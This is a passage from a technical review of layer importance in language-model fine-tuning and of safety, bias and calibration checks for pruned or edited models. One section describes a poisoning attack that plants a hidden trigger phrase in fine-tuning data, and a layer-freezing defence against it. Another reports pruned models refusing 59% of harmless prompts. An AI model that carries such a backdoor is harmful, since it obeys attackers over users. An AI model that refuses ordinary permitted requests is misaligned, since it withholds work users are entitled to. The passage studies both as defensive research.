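They selected the top 75% of matrices for each of three datasets, then measured the overlap between two datasets as the number of matrices in both selections divided by the number in either. The overlap was about 0.90 in both Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. Two random selections of that size would score about 0.60, so the agreement is above chance, but by less than the 0.90 alone might suggest. The overlap between the two models was only 0.70, which suggests that the important matrices depend largely on the model. Selecting three quarters of all matrices also can't show that the important ones lie in a narrow range of depths.

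Freezing the least important quarter of the matrices during training slightly improved Llama 2 7B, raising its MMLU score from 44.6 to 45.8 and its score on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversation, from 3.98 to 4.15. Freezing the first matrices instead lowered the MT-Bench score to 3.71, while freezing the last ones left it at 3.99. Training the early layers therefore seems to matter somewhat for conversation, whereas BERT could learn many tasks with its early layers frozen. The score differences are small and come from one model and one dataset.

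### Predicting which layers fine-tuning will change

Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models*, looked for a way to predict which layers fine-tuning will change most. They call a layer critical if restoring it and its neighbours to their earlier weights after fine-tuning greatly increases the loss. The ranking of layers was similar across the five datasets they used for fine-tuning, which is why they call the critical layers data-oblivious.

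To predict the ranking, they run sample texts through the model before fine-tuning and compare its layers by centred kernel alignment (CKA):

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

Each row of X is one text's vector at one layer, and the same row of Y is that text's vector at another layer, both after subtracting the layer's average vector. ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. CKA is 1 if the texts have the same arrangement relative to one another at both layers, even if the arrangement is rotated or enlarged. If each vector had only one entry, CKA would be the square of the ordinary correlation. For example, if three texts had values −1, 0 and 1 at the first layer, CKA would be 1 if their values at the second were −2, 0 and 2, and 0 if they were 1, −2 and 1.

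The researchers average each layer's CKA with its neighbours. A low average means the representation is changing quickly at that depth. In Llama 2 7B Chat, the representation changed quickly between layers 8 and 14 on all five datasets, and changed little after layer 15.

Fine-tuning usually changed the layers with low averages most. Across five chat models and five datasets, the rank correlation between the average and the increase in loss ranged from −0.51 to −0.97. In Llama 2 7B without chat training, it ranged only from −0.31 to 0.15, so the method seems to work only on models that have had some instruction training. The correlation was negative in all 25 chat-model cases, which is unlikely to happen by chance, although both measures group neighbouring layers, which makes a strong correlation by chance more likely.

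This result differs from those of the BERT studies, in which fine-tuning mostly changed the late layers. That may be partly because the studies used different measures. Merchant and colleagues measured how much fine-tuning rearranged a layer's vectors, while Liu and colleagues measured how much performance the model loses when the changes are undone.

Liu and colleagues then used the prediction to defend against an attack in which someone plants examples in fine-tuning data so that a hidden phrase makes the model comply with harmful requests. The researchers fine-tuned three models on such data, with either all layers trainable or five layers frozen. The table shows the percentage of answers that GPT-4 gave the worst harmfulness rating.

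| Model | Before fine-tuning | No layers frozen | Five least critical frozen | Five most critical frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.0 | 35.0 | 17.7 | 9.0 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 0.0 | 22.0 | 12.7 | 2.2 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 5.3 | 74.3 | 51.7 | 42.7 |

Freezing the critical layers worked best, but freezing the others also helped considerably, so some of the protection comes from training fewer layers. Freezing the critical layers was far from enough for Phi-3 Mini. It may also slow useful learning, because Llama 2 7B Chat learned new tasks faster when the researchers trained only its five critical layers than when they trained only five others.

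### Checks before using a pruned or edited model

A refusal test should report unsafe and harmless prompts separately. Before pruning, Qwen2.5 1.5B refused 97% of unsafe prompts and 51% of harmless ones. After Dhoka and colleagues pruned it and gave it recovery training without safety examples, it refused 50% of unsafe prompts and 6% of harmless ones. Its combined safety score was 99% of the original, even though it now answered half of the unsafe prompts. When the recovery training included safety examples, the model became overcautious again and refused 59% of harmless prompts. Developers therefore need to repeat the test after recovery training and read some of the answers in case the model is producing nonsense.

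Pruning can increase refusals as well as reduce them. In *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026), a pruning method designed for safety raised the refusal rate on one test from 55.7% to 93.2%. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether the model also refuses more harmless requests.

Bias needs its own test because it can increase with little change in perplexity. Rath and Maliakkal asked models questions about people that the given text did not contain enough information to answer. When they removed half the individual weights of Mistral 7B, perplexity rose only from 4.37 to 4.52, but the share of stereotyped answers rose from 28% to 52%, well above the 33% expected from guessing. Gemma 2 9B and Phi-3.5 Mini did not become more biased with half their weights removed. With 70% of its weights removed, Gemma gave 33% stereotyped answers, but its perplexity had risen more than sevenfold and it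 may have been guessing.

Averages can also hide differences between groups of users. For a model with half its weights removed, *Beyond Perplexity* (2024) reports a perplexity of 39.5 on tweets in African American English and 27.3 on tweets in white-aligned English. Part of that gap may have existed before pruning, so developers should run the same comparison on the intact model.

If people will rely on a model's stated confidence, developers should check its calibration, or how well its confidence matches its accuracy. A model that is 90% confident in each of 100 answers but gets only 70 right is overconfident by 20 percentage points. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) found that removing attention components worsened calibration in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and that calibration sometimes fluctuated much more than accuracy. In a Qwen model, calibration improved on sentiment tests.

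Models that use other software should be tested on function calling, the ability to write correctly formatted requests to other programs. All four models that Dhoka and colleagues pruned kept at most 5% of this ability. After training on a million tokens spread evenly over six kinds of example, the models recovered to between 54% and 97% of their original function-calling scores, but to only 15% to 38% of their original mathematics scores, so a model that does well on one written task may still do poorly on another.

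Damage from factual edits can build up slowly and then become severe, so an edited model needs testing on unrelated facts and general ability after each batch of edits. It also needs testing on whether it still refuses harmful requests, because researchers often edit layers 4 to 8 in Llama models, close to the depths where some of the refusal studies described here found the effects of safety training. Those studies did not cover factual edits.
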